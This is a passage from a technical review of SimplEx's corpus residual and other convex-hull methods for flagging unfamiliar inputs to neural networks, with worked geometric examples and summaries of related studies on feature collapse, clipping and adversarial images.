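where xᵢ is the feature's value for the corpus patient, xᵢ⁰ is its baseline value, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the corpus patient. In practice SimplEx replaces the integral with a sum over 200 steps.

The integrated Jacobian has as many numbers as the latent representation, so SimplEx reduces it to a single one:

pᵢ = (h − h⁰) · jᵢ / ‖h − h⁰‖²,

where h⁰ is the baseline patient's representation. A positive pᵢ means that the feature moves the representation from the baseline towards the new patient, and a negative one means that it moves it away. Multiplying each pᵢ by the corpus patient's weight gives the contribution of that feature. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the contributions of all features of all corpus patients add up to 1 when the blend reproduces the new patient exactly.

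For patients with a large residual, the contributions generally don't add up to 1. Patient P from the earlier triangle is at (4, 3), and the nearest blend is at (2.56, 1.08). If the baseline is at (0, 0), P's contributions add up to only 0.54. Whenever the baseline lies in the corpus hull, the sum falls short of 1 by at least the squared residual divided by the squared distance from the baseline to the new patient. The integrated Jacobian is therefore least complete for the patients who trigger a warning. It also describes what connects a patient to the corpus, so the doctor cannot use it to find out which features made the patient unusual.

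To test the method, Crabbé and colleagues measured how much the residual changed when they damaged the corpus images. They reconstructed 100 digit images from a corpus of 500, then blackened the most important pixels in every corpus image, as ranked by the projected Jacobian. The residual should rise if these pixels mattered for the reconstruction. They compared the rise with that from blackening pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, an established method that measures each pixel's contribution to an output score.

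Blackening a few pixels chosen using the Jacobian raised the residual significantly more than blackening a few chosen using Integrated Gradients, but the two methods became equivalent as more pixels were blackened. The Jacobian was likely to have some advantage, because all changes in the representation affect the residual, and Integrated Gradients doesn't reflect those that leave the score unchanged. A comparison with randomly chosen pixels would have shown how much blackening any pixels raises the residual. The experiment supports the feature-level explanations, but it doesn't test detection, since the test images were all ordinary digits.

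### What ten clinicians thought

Crabbé and colleagues also showed ten clinicians a SimplEx explanation for a prostate-cancer patient called Joe, whom the model expected to die of the disease. The explanation gave a weight of 66% to Bill, who had died of it, and 34% to Max, who had survived. The clinicians rated five statements on a scale from 0 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
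|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the corpus weights are important | 6 (1 strongly) | 1 | 3 (1 strongly) |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 (3 strongly) | 3 | 2 (both strongly) |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 (5 strongly) | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the corpus patients | 4 (1 strongly) | 1 | 5 (3 strongly) |
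| If Bill had not died of his cancer, the prediction for Joe would be doubtful | 6 (2 strongly) | 1 | 3 (2 strongly) |

Only the statement about features had overwhelming support. Crabbé and colleagues write that most of the clinicians thought equal weights would hide valuable information, but only five out of ten did.

The clinicians were divided over choosing the corpus, which Crabbé and colleagues present as one of SimplEx's main advantages. They reply that the option has no drawback, because a doctor who doesn't want to choose can use a random sample of the training data. This is reasonable for explanations, but warnings need a separate threshold for each corpus.

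The survey covers opinions about a single explanation. None of the statements concerned the residual, and the clinicians made no decisions with it. It remains untested whether a warning based on the residual would improve a doctor's judgement.

### Later uses and an independent test

Later medical work has mostly used SimplEx for its explanations. *AutoPrognosis 2.0*, a software package for building clinical prediction models, includes SimplEx as its example-based method, alongside tools that score feature importance.

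Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, used the method with a network that predicts when an intensive-care patient could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. With infectious-disease clinicians, they designed a display of similar past patients that shows each patient's importance and how much each of the patient's features contributed. It also shows whether the model was right about these patients, so a doctor can make the check that Crabbé and colleagues recommend.

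Bolton and colleagues used SimplEx to explain individual predictions, but their data would also suit a test of the residual. They developed their model on 8,694 stays at one Boston hospital and then adapted it to 1,668 stays at other American hospitals, where the patients were generally sicker. The best model's AUROC for predicting a switch was 0.80 in Boston and 0.72 elsewhere. They did not test whether the residual, measured against a Boston corpus, would have identified the patients responsible for the drop.

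There are few independent tests of the residual as a warning, and one of them contradicts the original results. In the unpublished report *Quantifying a Global Measure of Confidence Using the Simplex Method*, Johl averaged the residual over a whole test set to measure how far a network was extrapolating. He trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then replaced more and more of the zeros in the test set with twos. The average residual fell, although it should have risen. The result was similar when he added images of colon tissue to the test set of a network trained to recognise cancer in images of lung tissue.

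Johl's digit network had only two units in its last hidden layer, so he could plot the representations. The zeros lay along one axis, the ones along the other, and the twos between them, near the middle of the latent space. A blend of zeros and ones can easily reach that region. In a layer with 50 numbers, like the one in which Crabbé and colleagues tested letters, unfamiliar inputs can leave the hull in many more directions. The small layer cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the average residual also fell in the tissue network, which had a larger layer.

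An unfinished search may also have contributed. Johl reports that SimplEx moved ordinary digits towards the centres of their clusters. With only two dimensions and a reasonably large corpus, most ordinary digits should lie inside the hull, and an exact calculation would not move them. SimplEx starts its search at the corpus average, which here lies between the two clusters and therefore close to the twos. If the search stopped early, the twos would have had the smallest residuals because they were nearest to the starting point. An exact solver would probably have given most zeros, ones and twos a residual of almost zero, which would remove the reversal but still leave the twos undetected.

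## Other detectors built on convex hulls

Long before SimplEx, statisticians used convex hulls to judge where a fitted model extrapolates. They worked with the raw inputs, and most only checked whether a new input lay inside the hull. More recent detectors measure how far outside the hull an input lies, build a separate hull for each class, or approximate the hull to save computation.

### The domain of a fitted model

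In the late 1970s, the statistician R. Dennis Cook named the convex hull of the inputs used to fit a regression the "independent variable hull". This hull was hard to compute with more than a few variables, so the usual rule replaces it with an ellipsoid. The rule counts an input as an extrapolation if its leverage is higher than that of every training input. Leverage grows with an input's distance from the average training input, relative to the spread of the data. The rule is still in use. *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics*, from the documentation of the statistics package JMP, describes it along with an alternative limit of three times the average leverage.

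The ellipsoid is convex and includes every training input, so it always contains the hull. The rule therefore never flags an input inside the hull, but it can miss one outside. In the triangle of corpus patients A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3), each corpus patient has a leverage of 1. A new patient at (2.4, 1.8) lies 0.48 outside the triangle, but his leverage is only 0.76, so the rule misses him. *Characterizing the domain of a regression model* (Carroll and Verdini, 1988) compares several common estimates of a regression's domain with the hull, and gives a simple procedure that uses the hull to sort new inputs into interpolations and extrapolations.

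Pierre Courrieu brought the idea to neural networks in 1994. He measured the distance from a new input to the convex hull of the training inputs and called it exteriority. Exteriority is the corpus residual computed on raw inputs, with the whole training set as the corpus. *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Pelillo, 1996) reports that in Courrieu's experiments, a network's error on new points rose with their exteriority, though low exteriority did not guarantee a correct answer. The SimplEx tests did not measure whether error also rises with the corpus residual.

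Pelillo also gave a new way to compute the distance. It starts from equal weights, as SimplEx does, but at each step it multiplies each weight by its own factor and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The method needs no learning rate. On 1,000 random points in and around a square, it took a median of 81 steps and was almost exact, although a square, with only four corners, is a very easy case.

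### Extreme counterfactuals

Political scientists often use a fitted model to ask what would have happened under different conditions. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, argue that the answer can depend more on the choice of model than on the data. Suppose that two models, g₁ and g₂, fit the data about equally well and so nearly agree at a central point x*. If their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then

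‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − x*‖ + ‖g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)‖.

The further x is from the centre of the data, the more the two models' predictions can differ. This is only an upper limit, so the predictions may still agree, but if they don't, the data give no basis for choosing between them.

By a similar argument, a small corpus residual means that the prediction would change little if training had produced another final layer that fits the corpus equally well. Suppose two possible final layers, l₁ and l₂, differ by at most ε on every corpus patient. They also differ by at most ε on every blend, because a blend's scores are averages. For a new patient with residual r, they can therefore differ by at most ε + (‖l₁‖ + ‖l₂‖) · r.

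King and Zeng test only whether a new input lies inside the hull, which is simpler than measuring its distance from the hull. Earlier statisticians had rarely used this test with many variables because they tried to construct the hull first. King and Zeng instead use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to check whether a weighted average of the data points, with no negative weights, can equal the new input exactly. The check takes seconds even with a very large number of variables.

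King and Zeng applied the hull test to data on countries' political systems, economies and populations. A scenario in which Canada was an autocracy in 1996 lies outside the hull, because the data contain no autocracies similar enough to Canada in other respects, while one in which Poland became an autocracy in 1990 lies inside. They also recommend counting how many observations are close to the scenario, since a point inside the hull can still be far from all of them. For Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, about a quarter of the observations differed from the scenario by less than 10% of each variable's range, on average, compared with almost none for Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996.

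Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected in 2008 that the hull test is too conservative, since more points fall outside the hull as the number of variables grows or the sample shrinks. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng reran their critics' simulation and found that the average distance to the nearest match grows in the same way. They conclude that the test correctly reflects how sparse the data are. With ten variables, each divided into ten intervals, covering every combination of intervals would take ten billion observations.

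This is a good reply if the question is whether the data support a conclusion without relying on the model. But lying outside the hull is still not a useful warning for neural networks, because nearly every ordinary input can lie there.

### One hull for all the data

Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest detecting unfamiliar images by their distance from the convex hull of the training set. They measured this distance in raw pixel space, using the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, and found that it separated most new digits from CIFAR-10 photographs. They don't report an AUROC.

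The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart. MNIST digits are white on black with a black margin, so every blend of them also has a black margin. A photograph with a lighter border is far from the hull regardless of its subject, and average brightness alone would probably separate many of the images. Yousefzadeh and Mollick add that the hulls of unrelated datasets overlap even less in a network's feature space, but their published comparison of distances uses pixels.

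A single hull around all the classes also covers the gaps between them. In Johl's test of the residual, the unfamiliar twos lay between the zeros and the ones in the latent space, so convex combinations of the two classes could match them. Separate hulls for the zeros and the ones would have left most of that region uncovered.

### One hull per class

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser et al., 2022) adds a convex hull check to a nearest-neighbour detector. At each layer of a trained classifier, p-DkNN finds the labelled examples nearest to the new input and tests whether one class is significantly closer than the others. It combines the results across layers and abstains if no class stands out. An input far from all the examples can still pass this test if it is clearly closest to one class. p-DkNN therefore finishes by measuring the input's distance from the hull of the predicted class, and abstains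 if that distance exceeds a calibrated limit.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the full method on artificial two-dimensional data. They trained a small network on three round clusters, centred at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7). They then gave it points around (23, 3), well beyond the second cluster, and around (8, 3), between the first two. They set each method to accept 96.5% of ordinary points.

| Method | Accepted beyond the second cluster | Accepted in the gap |
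|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 100% | 91.5% |
| DkNN, the predecessor of p-DkNN | 100% | 99.9% |
| ReBeL, another test based on neighbours | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Trust Score, which compares distances to the classes | 4% | 0.5% |
| p-DkNN | 0% | 0% |

The hull step made every rejection beyond the second cluster and 47% of those in the gap, where inconclusive tests caused the other 53%. p-DkNN also rejected some ordinary points, but never because of the hull step, so the hull added no false alarms here. Trust Score did almost as well without a hull, so the experiment is better evidence for checking distance than for using a hull to do it.

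Using a separate hull for each class can also help with points in the gap between clusters. The point (8, 3) lies inside the hull of all three clusters combined, so its distance from that hull in the original coordinates is zero. But it lies outside each class's own hull, because it is 5 from the centre of each cluster, while even the furthest of 1,000 points in a cluster is usually less than 4 from its centre.

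This artificial example is the only experiment in the paper that isolates the hull step. Dziedzic and colleagues left out this step when they compared p-DkNN with ReBeL and Trust Score on images, and the simplified algorithm they used for their other image results also omits it. The image results are therefore evidence only about the neighbour tests. In one test of the simplified algorithm, after training on digits, p-DkNN accepted 18% of letters, compared with 20% for the network's confidence and 24% for DkNN.

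Using a separate hull for each class can cause more false alarms on ordinary inputs, because the distance to the hull of one class is never less than the distance to the hull of all the data. A patient whose features are halfway between those of a typical survivor and a typical fatal case may be medically ordinary, yet lie outside both hulls. Dividing a corpus of 100 patients by outcome also leaves fewer examples for each hull. None of these experiments compared one hull with several on the same real data, so it is unclear how often better detection in the gaps between classes would outweigh the extra false alarms.

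### Approximate hulls

Joswig, Kaluba and Ruff (2020), in *Geometric Disentanglement by Random Convex Polytopes*, also use one hull per class but approximate each from outside. Their Random Polytope Descriptor works in the latent space of an autoencoder. It picks random directions, finds how far the class's training examples extend along each one, and keeps the region within those limits. Setting each limit at the second- or third-farthest example instead makes the region less sensitive to a few bad records.

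The method uses scaling distance instead of Euclidean distance. Scaling distance is the factor by which the region must grow around a central point to reach the new input. Joswig and colleagues use the class average as the centre. A value of 1 means the input is on the boundary, and a higher value means it is outside. If there are several classes, the input's score is its lowest scaling distance.

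In the triangle, limits in only the four directions parallel to the axes would give a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high. Patient P, at (4, 3), is on its corner and scores 1, although his residual is 2.4. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8), which points from the triangle's longest side towards him, raises his score to 4. An approximation from outside can therefore miss an unfamiliar input if the input doesn't stand out along any of the directions used. This is a greater risk in 50 dimensions, where if an input is unusual in one direction, typically only about a seventh of its departure can be seen along a random one.

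The looser region is less likely than the exact hull to exclude ordinary inputs. Joswig and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, which has 6,000 training images in each class of clothing. If the autoencoder treats new and training images alike, a new image has about a 1 in 6,001 chance of lying farther along any fixed direction than every training image in its class. With 640 directions, its chance of lying outside the region is at most about 11%, whatever the number of dimensions. The exact hull has no such limit. In the experiments, ordinary clothing images generally scored well below 1.

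The approximation is also fast. The exact hull of 6,000 points in 20 dimensions can have up to about 10³¹ faces. Joswig and colleagues built a region from 640 directions for a set of this size in under three seconds on a laptop processor, and scoring a new input took less than a millisecond. SimplEx also avoids constructing the faces, but it has to run a new search for every input.

Joswig and colleagues tested how well the regions fit the classes by using them to separate each class from the other nine. They compared this method with using the distance to each class's average, on both a plain autoencoder and a variational one, which adds a penalty that pushes the representations towards a standard normal distribution. The table shows their AUROC values averaged over the ten classes.

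| Images | Autoencoder | Random polytope | Distance to class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | plain | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Handwritten digits | variational | 0.976 | 0.945 |
| Clothing | plain | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Clothing | variational | 0.945 | 0.925 |

The polytopes usually performed better than the distance to an average, but that distance is a weak baseline because it treats every class as equally wide in all directions.

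Joswig and colleagues then trained both kinds of autoencoder on images of clothing and gave them handwritten digits as unfamiliar inputs. With the plain autoencoder, the digits scored clearly higher than the clothing, but with the variational one, the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. The penalty had separated the clothing classes better while also removing the information that distinguished clothing from digits. A latent space can therefore separate its training classes well and still be poor for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

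This difference between the autoencoders did not appear when they were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on photographs of house numbers, so the harm may depend on the data. The earlier result on digits is still a reason to retest the corpus residual whenever the training penalties change, even if the network's accuracy improves.

Earlier methods approximated hulls for one-class classification, in which a program learns from ordinary examples only. The approximate polytope ensemble of Casale, Pujol and Radeva (2014) projects the data onto random planes, computes a hull in each plane, and flags an input that falls outside at least one of them. Every input flagged this way is also outside the full hull, but the method can miss inputs that are outside the full hull and inside all the projected ones. In 2009, Liu and colleagues proposed rescaling hulls so that they follow the training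 data less closely.

### Volume instead of distance

*Tighten The Lasso* (Itai, Bar Ilan and Lazebnik, 2025) finds outliers within a dataset by measuring the volume of its convex hull. The algorithm temporarily removes each point on the hull in turn, recomputes the volume, and permanently discards the point whose removal shrinks the hull most. It repeats this until a stopping rule applies, then labels the discarded points as anomalies. One stopping rule uses the bend in the curve of hull volumes, where further removals start to reduce the volume much less.

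Volume and distance can rank inputs differently. The table gives four scores for new patients outside or inside the triangle. The scaling distance uses the exact triangle, and the last column shows the area the hull would gain if the patient joined the corpus.

| New patient | Corpus residual | Leverage | Scaling distance | Added area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 1.0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |
| (2.4, 1.8) | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
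| (4, 3) | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| (7, 0) | 3 | 3.63 | 3.25 | 4.5 |

The patient at (7, 0) is further from the triangle than P, but P adds more area because he faces the triangle's longest side. An input's effect on the volume therefore depends on the hull's width as well as the input's distance from the hull.

Rescaling hidden units cannot change the order of the patients in the last column, because an invertible linear change of coordinates multiplies every volume by the same factor. The residual lacks this property. Leverage and the exact scaling distance stay the same under such a change. Itai and colleagues warn that shearing the data can alter their results, but this can only happen because they reduce the number of dimensions before computing the hull.

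They need that step because volume quickly becomes impractical to compute. They estimate the worst case at n⁴ operations for n points, assuming that each hull takes about n², but hulls in higher dimensions can take far more. SimplEx's prostate-cancer corpus has 100 patients with 50 numbers each, so its hull could have up to about 7 × 10¹⁹ faces, while one step of the SimplEx search needs about 10,000 multiplications. A corpus of 50 patients or fewer would have no volume in this space, just as two points on a sheet of paper enclose no area.

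Itai and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets of 148 to 60,632 records, after compressing each to two dimensions. One of their two compression methods, t-SNE, keeps neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the hull of the compressed data may bear little resemblance to the hull of the original data. The results are therefore weak evidence about volume in the original space. The table compares the version that used t-SNE and the bend in the curve with the best three of seven competing methods. Precision is the share of flagged records that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the method flags. F1 combines the two, and a perfect F1 is 1.

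| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, all ten datasets | F1, four selected datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull volume | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| One-Class SVM | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The hull method flagged fewer records, and a larger share of its flags were correct, but it missed more than three quarters of the anomalies. Isolation Forest, which looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, had the best F1 overall. The hull method was ahead on the four datasets whose hulls shrank most in the first ten removals. A user can measure this shrinkage without knowing which records are anomalies, but four datasets are too few to show that it reliably predicts where the hull method will do better.

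The volume method fails when the anomalies are in the middle of the data. Itai and colleagues arranged ordinary points in a ring and placed anomalies at its centre. Isolation Forest identified them perfectly, with an F1 of 1, while the volume method scored 0 because it removes points from the outside. The other hull-based scores have the same weakness if they use a single hull for the whole ring. In the table of new patients, all four scores are lowest for the patient at (1.3, 1.0), who is near the centre of the triangle but 1.64 from the nearest corpus patient.

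## Inputs the residual fails to flag

The corpus hull covers the gaps between classes, so an unfamiliar input that falls in a gap can have a residual of zero. The residual can also be low because the network's representation omits what is unusual about the input, because a bad record has enlarged the hull, or because the input is ordinary but its correct answer has changed.

### Gaps between classes

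A program could print each corpus patient's weight beside his distance from the new patient. For the patient at (1.3, 1.0) in the triangle, whose residual is zero, the distances would be 1.6, 2.4 and 2.9. The doctor would see that the exact match is an average of three men, none of whom is close to the new patient.

Some training methods may push unfamiliar inputs into the gaps between classes. Outlier exposure trains a network on both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, and penalises confident answers on the unfamiliar ones. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) simulates this training by letting the representations themselves move, and the unfamiliar ones end up between two familiar classes. This suits a detector based on confidence, because the network is unsure there, but makes the residual less useful.

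Separate hulls for each class, or a local hull around the input's neighbours, leave much of a gap uncovered but can raise the residual of ordinary inputs. Density is another remedy. Sun and colleagues define the density at an input x as its average similarity to the N training examples:

p(x) = (1/N) · Σ κ(g(x), g(x′)),

where the sum runs over the training examples x′, and κ is a kernel, a measure of similarity that falls as the distance between two representations grows. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/2), the patient at (1.3, 1.0) has a density of 0.11. The lowest density among the three corpus patients is 0.33, so the rule of Sun and colleagues flags him.

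Their density threshold is too strict when examples are few, because each example's density includes its perfect similarity to itself. The patient at (4.1, 0) is only 0.1 from a corpus patient, yet his density of 0.332 is just below the threshold of 0.333. Setting the threshold from held-out patients would avoid this.

A region between two classes may contain many training examples that are hard to classify, such as fours that look like nines. Sun and colleagues treat inputs from such regions as a separate category, boundary inputs, with its own score. If the prostate-cancer model predicts that a man will survive, his boundary score would be his average similarity to validation patients whose deaths the model predicted correctly. With more than two classes, the score is the sum of these averages over all the classes that the model did not predict.

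Sun and colleagues tested the score on artificial digits made by mixing two digits in a latent space. The score flagged 96% of them, and 96% of its flags were correct. On a similar test with CIFAR-10 photographs, it flagged 98%, and 81% of its flags were correct. The training set for the digit test also contained artificial digits of this kind, so that result concerns ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind. An input in an empty gap would instead have a low density and count as OOD. The residual can be zero for both kinds of input.

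### Familiar patients with different outcomes

Concept shift can make a prediction wrong for a patient who looks familiar. The second misclassified British patient in the transatlantic study may be an example. When Crabbé and colleagues explained his prediction with American patients, every patient in the blend had features very similar to his, and the model had classified all of them correctly. When they used British patients, the most important one in the blend was a man the model had misclassified.

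Crabbé and colleagues conclude that similar patients in different countries can have different outcomes. They don't give this patient's residual, but a corpus with such close matches would probably reproduce his representation well. An American doctor would then have seen a coherent explanation and a low residual for a wrong prediction.

However, one patient is weak evidence of concept shift. A version of the same network classified only 85% to 86% of American test patients correctly. If its errors were scattered evenly, about one explanation in seven would have a misclassified patient at the top by chance. A hospital would need to compare error rates among many similar patients from each country.

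Sun and colleagues' third category covers inputs in error-prone regions, and its score is a systematic version of the British doctor's check. For a man the model predicts will survive, the score is his average similarity to validation patients who died although the model predicted they would survive. On a set of digits, half of which the network had misclassified, the score flagged 93% of the errors, and 92% of the digits it flagged were errors. On CIFAR-10, these figures fell to 72% and 69%.

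The score averages over the misclassified patients only, so it doesn't depend on how many there are and isn't a probability of error. If the errors had the same spread as the correct predictions, the score would be the same whether the model was wrong for 1% of patients or for 30%.

Validation can reveal concept shift only if the patients come from the doctor's own hospital and their outcomes are known. For prostate cancer, those outcomes can take years to become known.

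### Differences that never reach the representation

If two inputs have the same latent representation, they have the same residual. A ReLU unit can erase a difference between inputs. For example, a unit that computes 20 minus the antigen level, and replaces negative results with zero, outputs zero both for a level of 30 and for a mistyped level of 3,000. If every unit that uses the antigen level behaves this way, the error cannot raise the residual.

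Researchers call the general problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as what happens when a model maps some OOD inputs to representations that overlap with those of ordinary inputs. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), it happens because a classifier can do well on its training distribution while discarding much of its input.

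Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two animals' representations overlapped heavily. A score based on distance from the training classes separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues did not test the residual, but a blend of cat representations would probably reproduce those of many dogs closely, leaving a small residual.

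Li and colleagues also estimated how much information about unfamiliar images the last hidden layer retains. They trained a linear classifier on ordinary and OOD representations from four ImageNet networks, although a real detector would not have the OOD examples. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD images from ordinary ones. They treat the remaining error as a limit on every detector that uses these representations, but it need not limit the residual. If OOD inputs surrounded the hull, no linear classifier could separate them from ordinary inputs, but they would all have large residuals.

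Irrelevant variation can obscure a difference even when the representation captures it. Suppose an ordinary input differs from its nearest blend by 0.1 in each of 49 directions, which gives a residual of 0.7. An unfamiliar input with the same differences and a further 0.5 in a 50th direction has a residual of only 0.86. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best revealed a particular set of OOD images, the AUROC of their distance score rose by more than 0.1 on average. The best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a user can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

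*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) divides the remedies for feature collapse into two families. One trains the network to keep more information about its input. The other ties distances between representations to distances between inputs, often by requiring

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants a and b. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists penalties on the network's gradients and limits on its weight matrices as common ways to approach this condition. With such training, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that the densities of ordinary and OOD inputs no longer overlapped in its test.

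The lower limit, a, cannot hold for all possible images. The CIFAR-10 network that Yousefzadeh studied reduces 3,072 pixel values to 64 numbers, and any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same representation. The limit can hold at most for a narrower set, such as realistic photographs.

Even when a network avoids feature collapse and keeps distant inputs apart, it can place an unfamiliar input inside the convex hull of the training representations. If the input is far from every training example, its representation will be far from all of theirs, but a weighted average of those representations can still match it exactly, which makes the residual zero.

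### Small representations

Unfamiliar inputs often have unusually short representations, with numbers closer to zero. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated digits and added noise to photographs. The further the images were from the training data, the smaller the signals were in the networks' later layers. The networks' constants then dominated the output, which moved towards the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues found this shift in eight datasets of images and text, though not for adversarial inputs. Their results are compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem, in which confidence rises towards 1, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit.

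Whether shrinking lowers the residual depends on the point towards which the representations shrink. Let z be any point in the hull, and move h towards z until only a fraction s of the original distance between them remains. Moving the nearest blend ĥ towards z by the same fraction keeps it in the hull, so

r(z + s(h − z)) ≤ s · r(h).

Moving a representation halfway to the corpus average, for instance, at least halves the residual. But the representations in these studies shrink towards the origin, which may lie outside the hull. In a ReLU layer, where no activation is negative, the origin is outside the hull unless some corpus example is represented by all zeros.

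Suppose two classes form tight clusters at (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the hull is essentially the line between them. An unfamiliar input that starts at (3, 3) and shrinks towards the origin first approaches the hull and then moves away from it.

| Representation | Length | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.8 |

With more classes, the origin can be closer to the hull. If the clusters are all at distance R from the origin and at right angles to one another, the origin is R/√k from the hull of k classes. This distance is 0.71R for two classes, 0.32R for ten and 0.03R for 1,000. Shrinking toward the origin could therefore hide unfamiliar inputs much better in a network with many classes.

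In layers that allow negative numbers, the clusters can surround the origin. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with two numbers in its last hidden layer and found that photographs of house numbers gathered near the origin. If the ten familiar classes surrounded it, those photographs would be inside the hull. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) first subtracts the average training representation, which moves the origin to a point in the training hull. Familiar inputs then cluster around the weight vectors of their predicted classes, at some distance from the origin. An input whose representation is short in these coordinates would probably have a small residual. These studies measured the lengths of representations rather than their residuals, so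 how often shrinking lowers the residual remains an open question.

A representation with a small norm can be a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) passes random noise through a network, finds the centre of the resulting representations, and treats inputs as suspicious if their representations are close to that centre. Used alongside the residual, such a score could flag inputs whose representations have shrunk into the hull.

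Changing the training can also help. Ding and colleagues divide each image's scores by its average distance to the decision boundaries before computing the training loss. An earlier method, which divides by the length of the score vector, compressed the representations into a few directions, leaving fewer directions in which unfamiliar inputs could fall outside the hull. With the new method, the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score for a CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.927 to 0.978 on house numbers, but only from 0.897 to 0.910 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10.

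### Extreme and mislabelled examples

The mistyped corpus record at (8, 6) brought patient P into the hull, but extreme examples can also occur without typing errors. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most training representations lie near a common centre but some lie far from it. In the hidden unit they examined, these extreme examples were on average closer to unfamiliar images of a similar kind than to ordinary ones.

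Their remedy is to clip the training representations, which leaves the network unchanged. For each hidden unit, they compute the average value and how far each example's value is from that average. They then choose a limit on this distance that most examples satisfy, and move any value beyond the limit back to the limit.

Tests of the method on ImageNet used several distance scores. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a nearest-neighbour score missed 30.4% of unfamiliar nature photographs before clipping and about 24.8% after it. The best combination reduced the average share missed on five out-of-distribution datasets from 27.9% to 25.3%. On images of textures, which differ more from the training data, clipping maintained or slightly improved the results.

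They did not test clipping with a hull, where extreme examples probably do more harm. A bad record affects a nearest-neighbour score only for inputs close to it, but it extends the hull to include everything between itself and the other examples. Clipping may not undo this. If the training examples are A, B, C and the record at (8, 6), setting each limit at the second-largest deviation moves the record only to (6, 4.5), and P is still inside the hull. In a large corpus, one record would hardly affect the averages or the limits, so clipping would move it much closer to the other examples.

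Clipping can extend the hull in a new direction because it changes each number separately. If the corpus has examples at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (10, 5), P's residual is 0.89. Limiting the first number to 4 moves the last example to (4, 5), outside the original triangle, and P's residual falls to zero. It therefore makes sense to check how clipping a corpus affects detection.

The residual does not use labels, so a wrong label can affect it only indirectly, if the network trained on that label and learned to place the example in an odd position. The danger is greater when each class has its own hull. A survivor wrongly recorded as a cancer death would extend the hull of fatal cases to the survivors' cluster, covering part of the gap that would otherwise lie between the two hulls.

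Removing every odd example also has a drawback. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) studies training examples that are hard for a network to classify, often because they resemble two classes. It compares four explanation methods based on estimates of influence. The table gives results for ordinary influence functions and for RelatIF, which suppresses such examples. Each explanation contains two examples.

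| | Influence functions | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the examples to the input | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Share of the training set that ever appears in an explanation | 9.5% | 36.6% |
| Share of examples that reveal a planted rule | 76% | 20% |

For the last row, they planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling every French message as spam, and checked whether explanations of French messages contained other French messages. RelatIF gave more varied and relevant examples but mostly missed the rules, because it suppressed hard examples, including those that followed or broke the rules.

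SimplEx chooses examples by their position in representation space, so hard examples don't necessarily keep appearing in its explanations as they do with influence functions. Removing all the hard examples would still be a mistake, because an unusual but correct record may be the best match for the next patient of that kind.

### Adversarial and ambiguous images

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly to make a network give a different answer. Yousefzadeh measured how such changes affected CIFAR-10 test images in the last hidden layer. One image was 0.845 from the training hull and 2.494 from the nearest decision boundary. Its adversarial version, which the network misclassified as an aeroplane, was 0.0001 from a boundary, and its residual was about a quarter lower, at 0.640.

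Yousefzadeh reports that standard adversarial methods generally move images towards the hull, and attributes this to their use of a model that learned from the training set. A simpler geometric reason may be that the boundary between two classes runs between their clusters, so moving an image towards another class can also bring it closer to blends of images from both classes.

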